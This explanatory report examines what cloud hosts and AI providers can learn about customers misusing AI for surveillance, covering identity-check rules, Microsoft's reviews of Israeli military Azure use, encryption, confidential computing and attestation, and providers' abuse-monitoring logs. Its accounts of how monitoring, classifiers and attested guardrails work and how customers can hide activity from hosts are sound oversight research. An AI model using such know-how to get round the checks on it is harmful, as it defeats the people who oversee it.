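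McDonald and Bar Or considered internet providers, governments and people on the same wireless network, but a cloud host can be in the same position. If the agency runs its search program on one company's cloud and sends questions to another company's model, the first company carries the encrypted answers. It could try to train a classifier to recognise questions about tracking people. Nobody has shown that this would work, and questions about tracking a suspect may resemble questions about tracking a parcel.

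Working out the topic of a conversation from packet sizes would also be hard to reconcile with a promise like Microsoft's not to analyse content. A customer could reasonably object that it has much the same effect as reading the conversation.

### Should hosts have to know their customers?

"Know your customer" rules require banks to check who their customers are and where their money comes from. Several proposals would apply similar rules to cloud hosts. Without such rules, a host that closes an abusive customer's account may soon be serving the same customer under another name.

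In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would require American companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, to verify the identity of foreign customers. According to the law firm Blank Rome, they would also have to report foreign customers they knew were training large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. The department could restrict or ban access for certain foreign customers or countries.

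The proposal covered far more than AI. Its definition of infrastructure included proxy services and the systems that translate website names into network addresses, according to Slack, Duffy and colleagues in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. Critics of broad identity checks, including a US advisory committee on telecommunications that Heim and colleagues cite, had already argued that the checks would harm privacy and put American hosts at a disadvantage while doing little against cyberattacks. Heim and colleagues preferred to focus on the few customers who rent enough chips to train the most advanced models. Hosts would vet these customers more thoroughly, whether domestic or foreign, and check who ultimately owns them.

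It is unclear whether the Commerce Department still plans to adopt the 2024 proposal. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence* traces it to a 2021 executive order on cyberattacks and the 2023 executive order on AI. The government rescinded the AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for part of the proposal.

Another US rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, gives many hosts a strong reason to check who owns their customers. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around export controls by renting chips in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies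 with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

The rule sets the threshold at a "total processing performance" of 12 million. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 16,000, so 750 such chips reach the threshold. The customer with 1,000 chips in the earlier example would exceed it.

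To apply this rule, a host has to find out where its customer's parent company is based and add up the computing power it provides. It can do both without reading any content, although a customer may use a front company to hide its owner. But the threshold depends on ownership and the amount of computing power, so the host would not learn from it that the agency was carrying out surveillance. If the agency belonged to a country outside the listed group, it could rent 1,000 chips to analyse phone calls without triggering this licence requirement.

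## How did Microsoft find evidence about the Israeli military's use of Azure?

In 2025, Microsoft investigated twice whether the Israeli military was breaking Microsoft's rules. The first review found no breach. Four months later, the second led Microsoft to switch off some of the military's services. Microsoft did not open the military's files in either review. It relied on its own staff and records, so the reviews are a rare test of what a cloud provider can establish without reading customer content.

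### The first review

Journalists had already published some of the relevant metadata. In February 2025, Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) reported figures from internal Microsoft data in the Associated Press article *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*. In March 2024, the Israeli military used nearly 200 times as much Microsoft and OpenAI technology as it had shortly before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. By July 2024, the data it stored on Microsoft's servers had doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes. It also made heavy use of transcription and translation tools. An Israeli intelligence officer told them that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages gathered through mass surveillance.

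Microsoft (2025) published the result of its first review in May. The company had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. It said it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, and no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. It also said it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds.

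*Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025) noted that Microsoft did not name the outside firm or publish its report. Microsoft also would not say whether anyone had consulted the Israeli military. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which documents the reviewers read or whom they questioned.

The question was also hard to answer from Microsoft's records, because the military chooses its targets in its own systems. Microsoft's invoices would be much the same whether or not an airstrike followed, and its employees could report only what they knew and were willing to say.

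### The Guardian's report

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian published an investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call into Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit comparable to the US National Security Agency. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in a separate area of Azure that Microsoft had customised for it. The reporters drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

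The documents suggested that the military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands by July 2025, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. Israeli sources said the project was meant to store "a million calls an hour". Three of the sources said the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza.

Microsoft's engineers had worked with the unit daily, according to one internal document. The unit had told the company that it intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure. An intelligence source said the unit was not supposed to tell Microsoft's local executives exactly what the data was. But the executives knew that the unit had run out of space and that the files were audio, and the source thought the rest was easy to guess.

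Microsoft denied this account. It told +972 Magazine that its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity and that it had never been aware of the surveillance of civilians or the collection of their calls. The Israeli military said that Microsoft had not been working with it on storing or processing data.

### The second review

Microsoft announced a new review on 15 August and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it, with technical help from a consulting firm. The reviewers searched business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages.

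Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave employees the first results on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He said the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's reporting, including information about the defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the Israeli military's denial.

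Microsoft could have got both findings from its billing records. The emails and documents may have contained more about what the military used the services for, but Microsoft has not published any of them. Smith did not say that the company had confirmed mass surveillance, but AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reported that the review had determined that Microsoft's products were helping to carry it out.

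Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, the accounts through which a customer buys a set of Azure services, and left the rest running. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former Microsoft employees, called the decision unprecedented but complained that it affected few services and only one military unit.

Microsoft also gave the ministry a chance to show that it had used the disabled services within the rules, but reports no answer that changed its decision.

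### Why did the second review find something?

Microsoft most likely found the evidence because The Guardian's report gave it specific details to check. Microsoft said the article contained "additional and precise allegations". The article named a military unit, a country where the data was stored, a type of file and a starting date of 2022. With those details, a reviewer could pull the invoices for the Dutch data centres, identify the subscriptions behind them and read the messages of the employees who managed those accounts. In May, the reviewers had only a broad allegation to investigate, and the customer had dozens of army units that bought cloud services.

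The same would be true of the agency that searches phone calls. If a journalist told the agency's cloud provider only that the agency was abusing its service, the provider might interview its sales team and find nothing. But if the journalist specified that one department had been storing intercepted calls in the Dutch region since March, an accountant could check part of the claim in an afternoon.

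The second review also asked an easier question, since it was about storage, which Microsoft bills for, and not about harm to people.

But a vague allegation does not fully excuse the first review, because the Associated Press had already reported the growth in storage, the transcription and the intelligence officer's account of mass surveillance. *Microsoft has a due diligence problem*, a 2025 briefing for the company's shareholders, points out that The Guardian relied partly on Microsoft's own documents and concludes that the first reviewers had not examined them, although they were available inside the company. Microsoft has not published either review in full, so it is unclear whether the reviewers missed the documents, never looked for them, or read them and drew a different conclusion.

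Some employees may also have told headquarters too little. According to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, from May 2026, Microsoft sent a team to Israel to examine the sales department that served the defence ministry. The team looked into a claim that local managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The country manager and several managers responsible for governance left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the Israeli office. Microsoft declined to respond to the report, and the claim remains an allegation. If true, it would help explain why dozens of interviews produced no evidence.

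### How much audio is 11,500 terabytes?

The reported volume can be converted into hours of audio:

hours = bytes × 8 ÷ (bits per second × 3,600)

A terabyte is 10^12 bytes, so 11,500 terabytes is 9.2 × 10^16 bits. At the standard telephone rate of 64 kilobits per second, the data would last about 1.44 × 10^12 seconds, or 400 million hours. +972 Magazine gives a figure of roughly 200 million hours, which implies audio files with twice as many bits per second. The answer depends heavily on the format:

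| If all 11,500 terabytes were | Assumed rate | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Calls, at the rate implied by +972 Magazine | 128 kilobits per second | 200 million hours |
| Calls, at the standard telephone rate | 64 kilobits per second | 400 million hours |
| Calls, compressed as on many mobile networks | 12 kilobits per second | 2.1 billion hours |
| Video from security cameras | 5 megabits per second | 5 million hours |

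If the archive held only calls stored at the standard rate, it would contain 400 million hours of them. Before Unit 8200 moved to Azure, it could store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, according to +972 Magazine. If the 400 million hours came from 50,000 suspects, each would account for 8,000 hours, or 11 months of nonstop talking. Spread over five million people, it would be 80 hours each, which is much more plausible. So an archive of this size would point strongly to the surveillance of a whole population if it held only calls.

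But the total covers Israeli military data in general, and the leaked documents did not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Suppose instead that the military recorded 50,000 suspects for an hour a day over three years. That would make about 55 million hours of calls, which would take up 1,600 terabytes, or about a seventh of the total. If calls took up only that much, they could all have come from targeted wiretaps. The rest might be drone footage, backups or office files. Based on the last row of the table, a thousand cameras recording continuously would fill all 11,500 terabytes in about seven months.

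Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* cites a smaller figure from The Guardian: up to 8,000 terabytes, held in the Netherlands and moved after the story appeared. If all of this data were calls, there would still be too much for targeted wiretaps to be a good explanation. Microsoft could use its billing records to work out how much storage each of the ministry's subscriptions used, and so how much belonged to the unit, but it has published no volumes. Even if it knew the total, it would need a file listing, a candid employee or the content itself to know how much was audio.

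### The data leaves Azure

Microsoft never learned from its review what the files contained or how the military used them. It may have already lost the chance to find out by the time the review began. In December 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's data protection regulator, citing screenshots from Microsoft employees. According to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025), the council alleged that the ministry started moving its data out of Europe on 7 August, the day after The Guardian's story and eight days before Microsoft announced its review. The council also alleged that Microsoft made the move possible by raising the limits on how much data the ministry could transfer at once.

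Microsoft replied that customers own their data, that the ministry had chosen to move it and that the move "in no way impeded our investigation". The last claim is plausible for the kind of investigation Microsoft conducted, because Microsoft still has invoices and emails after a customer removes its files, and raising a transfer limit creates another record. The reply does not address the council's other concern, that European authorities could no longer seize or audit the recordings. The regulator was still assessing the complaint when The Irish Times published its report.

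The Guardian's sources said that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services. Microsoft told The Irish Times that the customer eventually stored the data with another provider, which Microsoft did not name. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered Ynetnews' questions about the move. Amazon and Google already held Israel's main government cloud contract.

*Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that Israeli military officials told local media the unit had expected the cut-off and backed up its data, and that operations had not suffered. These officials had an interest in saying so. If they were right, Microsoft ended its part in storing the data without ending the surveillance, and lost even the billing records that had allowed it to investigate.

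### The final summary and its five measures

The law firm finished its work some time after September, but Microsoft did not publish a final summary until June 2026. In the meantime, rights groups used Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud* to accuse the company of withholding the findings it had promised. Microsoft said in its summary that the factual findings had not changed since September. The summary omits the departures from the Israeli office, as The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) noted. It also does not mention other Israeli units' use of Azure, which Microsoft had been investigating, according to Globes.

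The summary commits Microsoft to five measures:

- **Contracts:** It will improve its human rights checks before it signs national security contracts.
- **Security clearances:** It will review how it manages employees' clearances in certain countries outside the US.
- **Policy reviews:** It will periodically reconsider how its rules apply when a project or the political situation changes, and when it should investigate a customer more closely.
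- **Guidance:** It will train employees on what its rules mean in practice and when to raise a question with more senior staff.
- **Reporting:** Employees can report concerns about the use of its technology, anonymously if they wish, through a channel called Trusted Technology Review.

These measures are meant to bring out information that customers and employees already have, which fits the way this case came to light. None of them lets Microsoft see more of a customer's content. Microsoft doesn't explain the measure on clearances in detail, but an employee with an Israeli clearance might learn what a project is for and be forbidden by Israeli law to tell headquarters. The Decoder cites a Guardian report that the investigation considered whether Israeli employees felt divided loyalties between Microsoft and the military.

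Checks made before a contract is signed can work if the customer has to state its purpose. In the weeks after the October 2023 attack, Microsoft gave the Israeli government emergency help to rescue hostages, outside its normal contracts, approving some requests and refusing others. But a customer may conceal its purpose or change it later, and Microsoft would then depend on the periodic reviews and its employees to find out.

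### Can business records clear a customer?

Critics object that an inquiry limited to business records can never show that a customer has followed the rules. *Microsoft has a due diligence problem* argues that Microsoft limited its own ability to find abuse by choosing to let its privacy promises define what it could investigate. In a shareholder proposal, IPJC (2026), an American peace and justice organisation, argues that Microsoft may be unable to identify other cases, because journalists found the misuse before the company's own checks did.

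Smith said that Microsoft protects privacy as a fundamental right and does not open customers' content in this type of investigation. He added that this protection has business value because customers can trust the service. Microsoft's terms give it little express permission to open stored files. Smith also thanked The Guardian, whose outside sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

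Before Microsoft's annual meeting in December 2025, its board opposed a proposal for a report on how well the company's checks prevent misuse by customers, saying that Microsoft already had a robust programme and outside evaluations, according to The National's *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal* (2025). The proposal failed but won more than 26% of the votes, GeekWire reported.

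The critics are right about the limits of business records. Microsoft found no breach by the ministry in May, then cut off some of the ministry's services in September without having opened any files in between. Concern for privacy can justify leaving the files closed, but Microsoft still shouldn't treat a lack of evidence as a sign of compliance. In May, it could have said that its records would probably not reveal this kind of misuse. Instead, after listing what it could not see, it said it believed it had kept its human rights commitments in Israel and Gaza.

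A reviewer who opened the files could have confirmed that they were phone calls and estimated how many people were on them, but would not have known which calls led to an arrest or an airstrike. Microsoft's lawyers would also have had to listen to the private conversations of people who had already been spied on. A list of file types and sizes might have been a reasonable compromise, though it could also count as customer content.

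Microsoft also had more records to search in this case than a host often has, because its engineers had worked closely with the unit for years and written about it. By contrast, Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company that sought police customers, signed up for Azure in 2018 through a self-service website, according to Associated Press reporting cited in *Microsoft has a due diligence problem*. Microsoft has since closed that website. If a customer signs up online and never asks for help, a reviewer would have the bills and technical logs but few emails or meeting notes to explain them.

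## What do encryption and confidential computing hide from the host?

Microsoft did not open the Israeli military's files, as a matter of policy. A customer can encrypt its files so that the host cannot read them, whatever the host's policy. Encryption scrambles data with a key, a long secret number, and only someone with the right key can unscramble it. How much this hides from the host depends on who controls the key and on whether the host's computers only store the files or also have to process them.

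### Stored, moving and in use

Data is at rest while it sits on a disk, in transit while it crosses a network, and in use while a program works on it. Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that encryption has protected data at rest and in transit for years, but that this protection ends when an AI model processes a prompt, which then sits in the computer's memory in readable form.

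Encryption makes a recording look like random numbers, so the host's machines have to decrypt the agency's calls before speech software can find words in them. Ordinary encryption therefore protects the archive well against someone who steals a disk or taps a cable, but much less well against the host.

An agency that only needs storage can avoid this problem by encrypting the recordings on its own computers before uploading them and keeping the key to itself. The host can still see each file's size and upload date, and the agency has to download the recordings whenever it wants to transcribe or search them.

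### Who holds the key to a recording?

Cloud services usually encrypt a file with a data key, then encrypt that key with a second key kept in a separate key manager. To open the file, a service asks the key manager to decrypt the data key. For example, the cloud's speech service would do this to transcribe a recorded call that the agency uploaded.

By default, the provider creates and controls both keys. The speech service gets the data key, decrypts the call and transcribes it without involving the agency. An employee with enough permissions could also open the call, restricted only by the provider's internal rules. The agency would find out only if the provider told it, for example through a log such as Google's Access Transparency.

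The agency can instead use customer-managed keys, which usually stay inside the provider's system, but the agency decides who may use them and can switch them off. According to AWS's *Key stores* guide, AWS generates these keys in hardware security modules, devices built to protect keys, and the keys never leave them unencrypted. AWS's devices still do the decrypting, so AWS can technically decrypt the call while the key is active. The agency can check the log of key use, but the provider runs that log too.

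Google offers some customers a more detailed log, which gives a reason each time their key is used, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*. Google's staff may need a key to make backups, fix faults or check that the customer is following the terms of service. With some versions of the tool, the customer can refuse requests based on the reason given. If Google suspected the agency of tracking people and tried to decrypt the call, the agency could see the request and block it. But Google supplies the reasons, so the agency has to trust that they are accurate. Refusing requests can also stop Google's staff from providing support, according to Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications*.

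A customer can also keep the key outside the provider's system. In the setup described in AWS's *External key stores*, the agency runs its own key manager on its premises or in another cloud. AWS locks the data key with its own key, and the agency's key manager then locks it again, so neither side can unlock it alone. Whenever an AWS service needs to open the call, AWS must send a request to the agency, which can log and refuse it.

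If the agency disconnects its key manager, AWS can decrypt the call only if one of its services still holds a temporary copy of the unlocked data key, and only until that copy expires. But the agency's recordings become unavailable if its key manager breaks down, and they are lost for good if it loses the key. AWS advises that these risks outweigh the benefits for most customers.

With an external key, the agency has to approve a request before the speech service can transcribe the call, but the call is then readable in the memory of AWS's machines while they work on it. Google Cloud states that its own external key tool controls only the step from stored data to data in use.

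### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is meant to protect data during processing. A cloud server normally runs a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical machine among several customers and can read the memory of all of them. Suppose the agency rents a machine with confidential computing and installs its own speech model on it:

1. The processor sets aside a region of memory for the agency and blocks the hypervisor and the host's operating system from reading it. Engineers call this region a trusted execution environment.
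2. The processor encrypts everything it writes to the region with a key that the host's software never receives. It decrypts the data only inside the chip.
3. As the region starts up, the processor calculates a measurement, a short fingerprint of the software loaded into it. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
4. The processor puts the fingerprint in a report and signs it with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. The agency checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it meant to run. This is remote attestation.
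5. If everything matches, the agency's key manager sends the key for the recordings straight into the region. If the host had loaded altered software, the fingerprint would differ and the agency would withhold the key.

The last step is necessary because the memory key is temporary, as Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains. Cloud machines start and stop often, so the key to a permanent archive must come from elsewhere.

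Intel's version for whole virtual machines is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* points out that the strength of the evidence depends on the particular design, an up-to-date list of approved fingerprints and trust in the chip maker's signing system. The agency has to trust Intel or AMD instead of the host's staff.

The graphics processors (GPUs) that run most AI models need their own protection. Nvidia's confidential mode encrypts the links between the main processor and the GPU and between GPUs. Each GPU produces its own signed report, so the agency can check both kinds of chip before sending any data.

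Amazon's Nitro Enclaves isolate part of a rented server. AWS's own hardware and software enforce the isolation and sign the attestation report, so a customer who wants proof that AWS cannot see its data has to trust AWS's signature. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to oversee AI models in use, Nitro Enclaves protect work on the CPU, and AWS does not offer Bedrock's models inside an enclave.

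Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated some of these protections, and chip makers generally say they did not design the protections to withstand such attacks. The agency therefore still depends on the locks and guards at the host's data centre. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes newer designs in which the customer also checks that it is using a specific registered machine in a secured building.

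### How much does it slow AI down?

Three recent studies compared how AI models run on Nvidia GPUs with and without confidential mode. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) used the H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) ran two open-weight models on a single H100 rented from Google Cloud. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested up to eight of the newer B200 chips.

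| Study | Chips and work | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, inference | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, inference | 15% for the smaller model, 17% for the larger |
| Asad and Grunseid | One to eight B200s, inference with tuned software | Under 1% to about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, inference with standard software or unfavourable work | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |

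At Wang and colleagues' rates, the agency would have to rent about a fifth more chips to do the same work. Users would also wait 22–28% longer for the first word of an answer.

The results vary so much because confidential mode barely slows the GPU's calculations but does slow its communication. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer because it had to pass through an encrypted channel. In a simplified test program that sent 181 instructions per step of text generation, each step took 6.4 milliseconds instead of 2.6. When they bundled the instructions together, confidential mode added less than 4% to the time.

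Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company that sells confidential computing, so they have an interest in a low figure. But they compared identical set-ups on the same machine and also published the unfavourable results. They did not test whether the protection works.

### Who controls the software inside?

Confidential computing moves readable data into a protected region, but the data must still be readable there. A language model turns each piece of text into numbers whose meaning it learned from ordinary text during training, so encrypted text would give it the wrong numbers and it would produce nonsense. Software inside the region therefore has to decrypt the prompt, run the model and encrypt the answer, and whoever controls that software could make it keep a copy of the readable text.

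If the agency loads its own software and an open-weight model, the host cannot read the calls. AWS or Microsoft could no longer gain access by changing its contract and would have to find a way around the hardware.

With a managed model, the provider writes the software. Attestation lets the agency confirm which program is running, but not what that program does. A program that sent a copy of every prompt to the provider would still pass attestation, so somebody has to examine the code. Cohere, a Canadian AI company that began offering confidential computing in its Model Vault service in September 2026, plans to publish the full software so that auditors can check that it does not record or leak data, according to Kerner.

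Two smaller providers were breached in November 2026 despite using this hardware. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that one had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and that an attacker exploited a flaw in the software the other ran inside the protected region. Volunteers, who do most of the checking of such services, had spotted part of the second problem months earlier but hadn't seen how an attacker could use it. In a third service, four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, had missed a weakness that could let an insider read users' answers.

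### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too complex for a phone or laptop. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires the service to use personal data only to answer the request and not to keep it afterwards. Nobody except the user, not even Apple's staff, may see the data at any point.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute first ran on Apple's own servers. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would also run on Google Cloud, using Intel processors with TDX and GPUs from Nvidia's Blackwell family, which includes the B200. Google now hosts the requests that run there, so Apple has to protect its users' data from the company that owns the machines.

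Apple's devices trust only servers running software that Apple has cryptographically approved, so Google cannot substitute its own. Apple also keeps a permanent list of all the Google hardware in the service, which makes it harder to add a tampered machine. For parts that could leak data, Apple requires proof from at least two independent vendors. Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone to stop attacks by people with privileged access outside the protected region.

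Apple could still approve a version of the software that copied requests. To let outsiders check for this, it promises to publish every program the service runs and to give security researchers access to live servers in a research mode. A researcher could find the copying code, though it might take time. When Apple announced the move to Google Cloud, it said it would phase in the full set of protections during a preview over the summer.

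Apple's rules also prevent it from investigating misuse afterward, because it keeps no requests to review. If the agency bought transcription from a service with the same rules, the provider could not respond to a journalist's accusation by reviewing past calls. It also could not easily start monitoring the agency, because Apple's rules include "non-targetability", meaning nobody should be able to single out one user's data.

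### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption would let a host run a model on data it can't read. The customer encrypts its numbers, and the host adds and multiplies them in encrypted form. When the customer decrypts the result, it is nearly the same as if the host had used the original numbers. But an encrypted number can go through only a limited series of multiplications before the host has to refresh it. Refreshing is slow, and a language model needs a very long series of multiplications.

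The method is improving quickly but is still far from practical for large models. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) took up to 100 seconds to generate one token with Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model. In November 2026, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 21.6 seconds just to read a 128-token prompt with the same model on eight GPUs. The company Belfort released a faster system on 30 November, which reportedly generates about two tokens per second with a similar model on eight B200 chips (De Poorter, 2026, *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*). Belfort advises customers to use it only with test data.

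Suppose the agency wanted a 300-token summary of each of 24,000 calls, about a day's worth in the earlier example. At two tokens per second, one such system would take about 42 days to write the summaries one after another, not counting the time to read the transcripts. The most capable AI models are also much larger than the one Belfort used.

### What the host still sees

Even when a customer uses all of these protections, the host knows who rents the machines, when they run, which chips they use, how much data goes in and out, and how much the customer is billed. With an external key, AWS also sees every request it sends to the agency's key manager, so it can tell how often the agency opens its recordings. The host can still ask the agency questions or suspend its account.

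Nvidia's confidential mode switches off some detailed timing and profiling tools because they could leak information. But Asad and Grunseid found that the GPUs used no more energy in this mode than in normal operation, so a host could probably still use power readings to tell training from inference.

A provider that wants to hide its users' identities has to add other protections. For Private AI Compute, Google uses AMD-based hardware to shield users' data from the host. It also sends requests through relays run by other companies, so it cannot see the network address each request came from. But the security firm NCC Group found that the timing of traffic through a relay could reveal users under certain conditions, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). Google considered the risk low because so many people use the service at once. Relays would do little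 to hide the agency's identity, because it would still have to identify itself to open an account and pay.

### Proving that a check took place

The hardware that hides misuse from a host can also prove that a customer ran an agreed check. Suppose a model's developer and the agency agree that a classifier will screen every search for signs of tracking people without their consent. They build the classifier into the software for the protected region and record the software's fingerprint. The developer encrypts its model and releases the key only to a region running software with that fingerprint. If the agency removes the classifier, the fingerprint changes and the agency doesn't get the key. The developer therefore knows that the check is in place without seeing any of the agency's searches.

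*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the same idea to safety tests. An agreed test runs on a model inside a protected region, and the hardware signs the result. Anyone who later uses the model receives a signed record that links the model, its test result, the prompt and the response. If the model behaves badly, the user can show this record to a regulator as evidence that the test was inadequate.

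*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses attestation to show that an AI agent's guardrail, a program that checks what the agent does, ran. The proof does not show how well the guardrail worked, so a classifier that misses half of all surveillance would produce the same proof as one that catches nearly all of it.

AI companies are beginning to explore such systems. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a 2026 talk, the OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali argued that these tools can support strong safety checks without staff routinely reading users' data. Tetali also listed unsolved problems, including how users can appeal a decision and how to update the software. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI is testing safety monitoring that preserves zero data retention. Anthropic's *Developing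 Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes monitoring of logs that stay under the customer's keys.

*Beyond Training* estimates that AI companies could comply within two to three years if a regulator required them to run models in protected regions. The hardware already exists, and the remaining work is mostly building it into the services that customers use.

Fully homomorphic encryption would make such checks harder. A host could run a classifier on encrypted prompts, but the label would also be encrypted, so only the customer could read it.

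The developer can insist on a check only if it has a key to withhold. If the agency downloads an open-weight model, it already has the parameters and can leave the classifier out. The host could still require an approved check from anyone renting its confidential machines, and refuse to run any region without the right fingerprint. But it would then have to approve its customers' software before they could use it, and the agency could rent from another host that didn't require the check.

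## What do AI companies record when customers use their models?

A provider that runs a model without confidential computing has to process every request in readable form, so its programs can check each one as it arrives. A month later, the provider can review only what it stored about a request.

### One search, from login to suspension

An analyst at the agency might send forty pages of transcripts to a GPT model on Azure and ask for every call in which a certain lawyer mentions travelling abroad.

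The request includes an identifier for the agency's Azure resource, so Microsoft knows whose account it comes from, but not necessarily which analyst sent it or why. For most models, Microsoft does not ask customers to register before they start. Some providers also check the account's settings at this point. For example, if the agency had switched off storage on Amazon Bedrock and then requested a model that requires storage, AWS would block the request.

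Classifiers then check the prompt and the response for harmful content in real time, without storing the text. Customers can choose how severe the content has to be before the filter blocks it, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off. The analyst's search would probably pass, because a question about foreign travel contains nothing violent or obscene.

A second system analyses the agency's use over time. According to Microsoft, it bases a score on how often the classifiers find harmful content, how severe the content is and whether the behaviour looks deliberate. Repeated attempts to get around a model's safeguards (jailbreaks) raise the score. If the system flags the agency, another AI model usually checks a sample of the agency's prompts and responses without storing them.

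A person reads the sample only if the automated review is unavailable or its confidence is too low. Microsoft keeps text for human review in a separate store in the same region as the customer's service. Authorised employees use secured workstations to retrieve individual requests from this store. For services in the European Economic Area, these employees are also located in that area.

It is unclear how long Microsoft keeps this text. In September 2024, Microsoft stated that it stored all prompts and responses for up to 30 days. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, a customer pointed out that this figure no longer appeared (Simon, 2025). The October 2025 version of Microsoft's statement gives no period and does not specify whether Microsoft stores every prompt in case it needs one or only those that the system has flagged.

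If Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem. It may suspend customers who don't respond or whose abuse is severe or repeated. Automated systems can block a customer sooner. In May 2026, a start-up developer complained on the forum that they had been unable to set up any model for days after one test run. A Microsoft moderator replied that the abuse detection system had temporarily blocked the developer's OpenAI resource.

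Google has a similar procedure for developers who buy its Gemini models directly. Under its *Additional usage policies*, Google can email developers, limit their use, suspend them temporarily and, for serious violations, close their accounts. The closure can extend to other Google services.

### What OpenAI stores

OpenAI may keep its abuse-monitoring logs beyond the usual 30-day limit if the law requires it to, or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. OpenAI's description of these rules is undated but mentions a service that closed on 24 September 2026.

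OpenAI also stores some content so that its features work, and calls this "application state". If the agency's software uses the main service for generating responses, OpenAI keeps each response for at least 30 days by default. It keeps saved conversations until the customer deletes them.

An approved customer can choose between two ways to reduce what the provider records. Modified Abuse Monitoring removes prompts and responses from the abuse-monitoring logs but lets the customer keep using features that store content. Zero data retention (ZDR) also removes them from the logs, and it switches off optional response storage even if the customer's software requests it.

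ZDR does not cover features that need storage. If the agency uploads its transcripts as files, OpenAI keeps them until the agency deletes them or they reach an expiry date it has set. OpenAI may also hold an encrypted numerical form of a prompt for up to 24 hours to avoid processing the same text twice.

Both options have an exception for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI scans images and files as customers submit them. If a classifier detects possible abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to check, whatever the customer's settings. The exception would not apply to the agency's text searches.

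OpenAI can also withdraw either option for a particular customer and model if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. But it has to notify the customer in writing first, so a customer breaking the rules would have time to stop or move elsewhere.

Customers outside the United States may reduce OpenAI's logging for reasons unrelated to abuse monitoring. For example, a European police force that must keep its data in Europe can choose European storage only if OpenAI has approved it for Zero Data Retention (ZDR), Modified Abuse Monitoring or a related arrangement. Keeping the data in Europe can therefore leave OpenAI with fewer transcripts to check.

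### How the other providers compare

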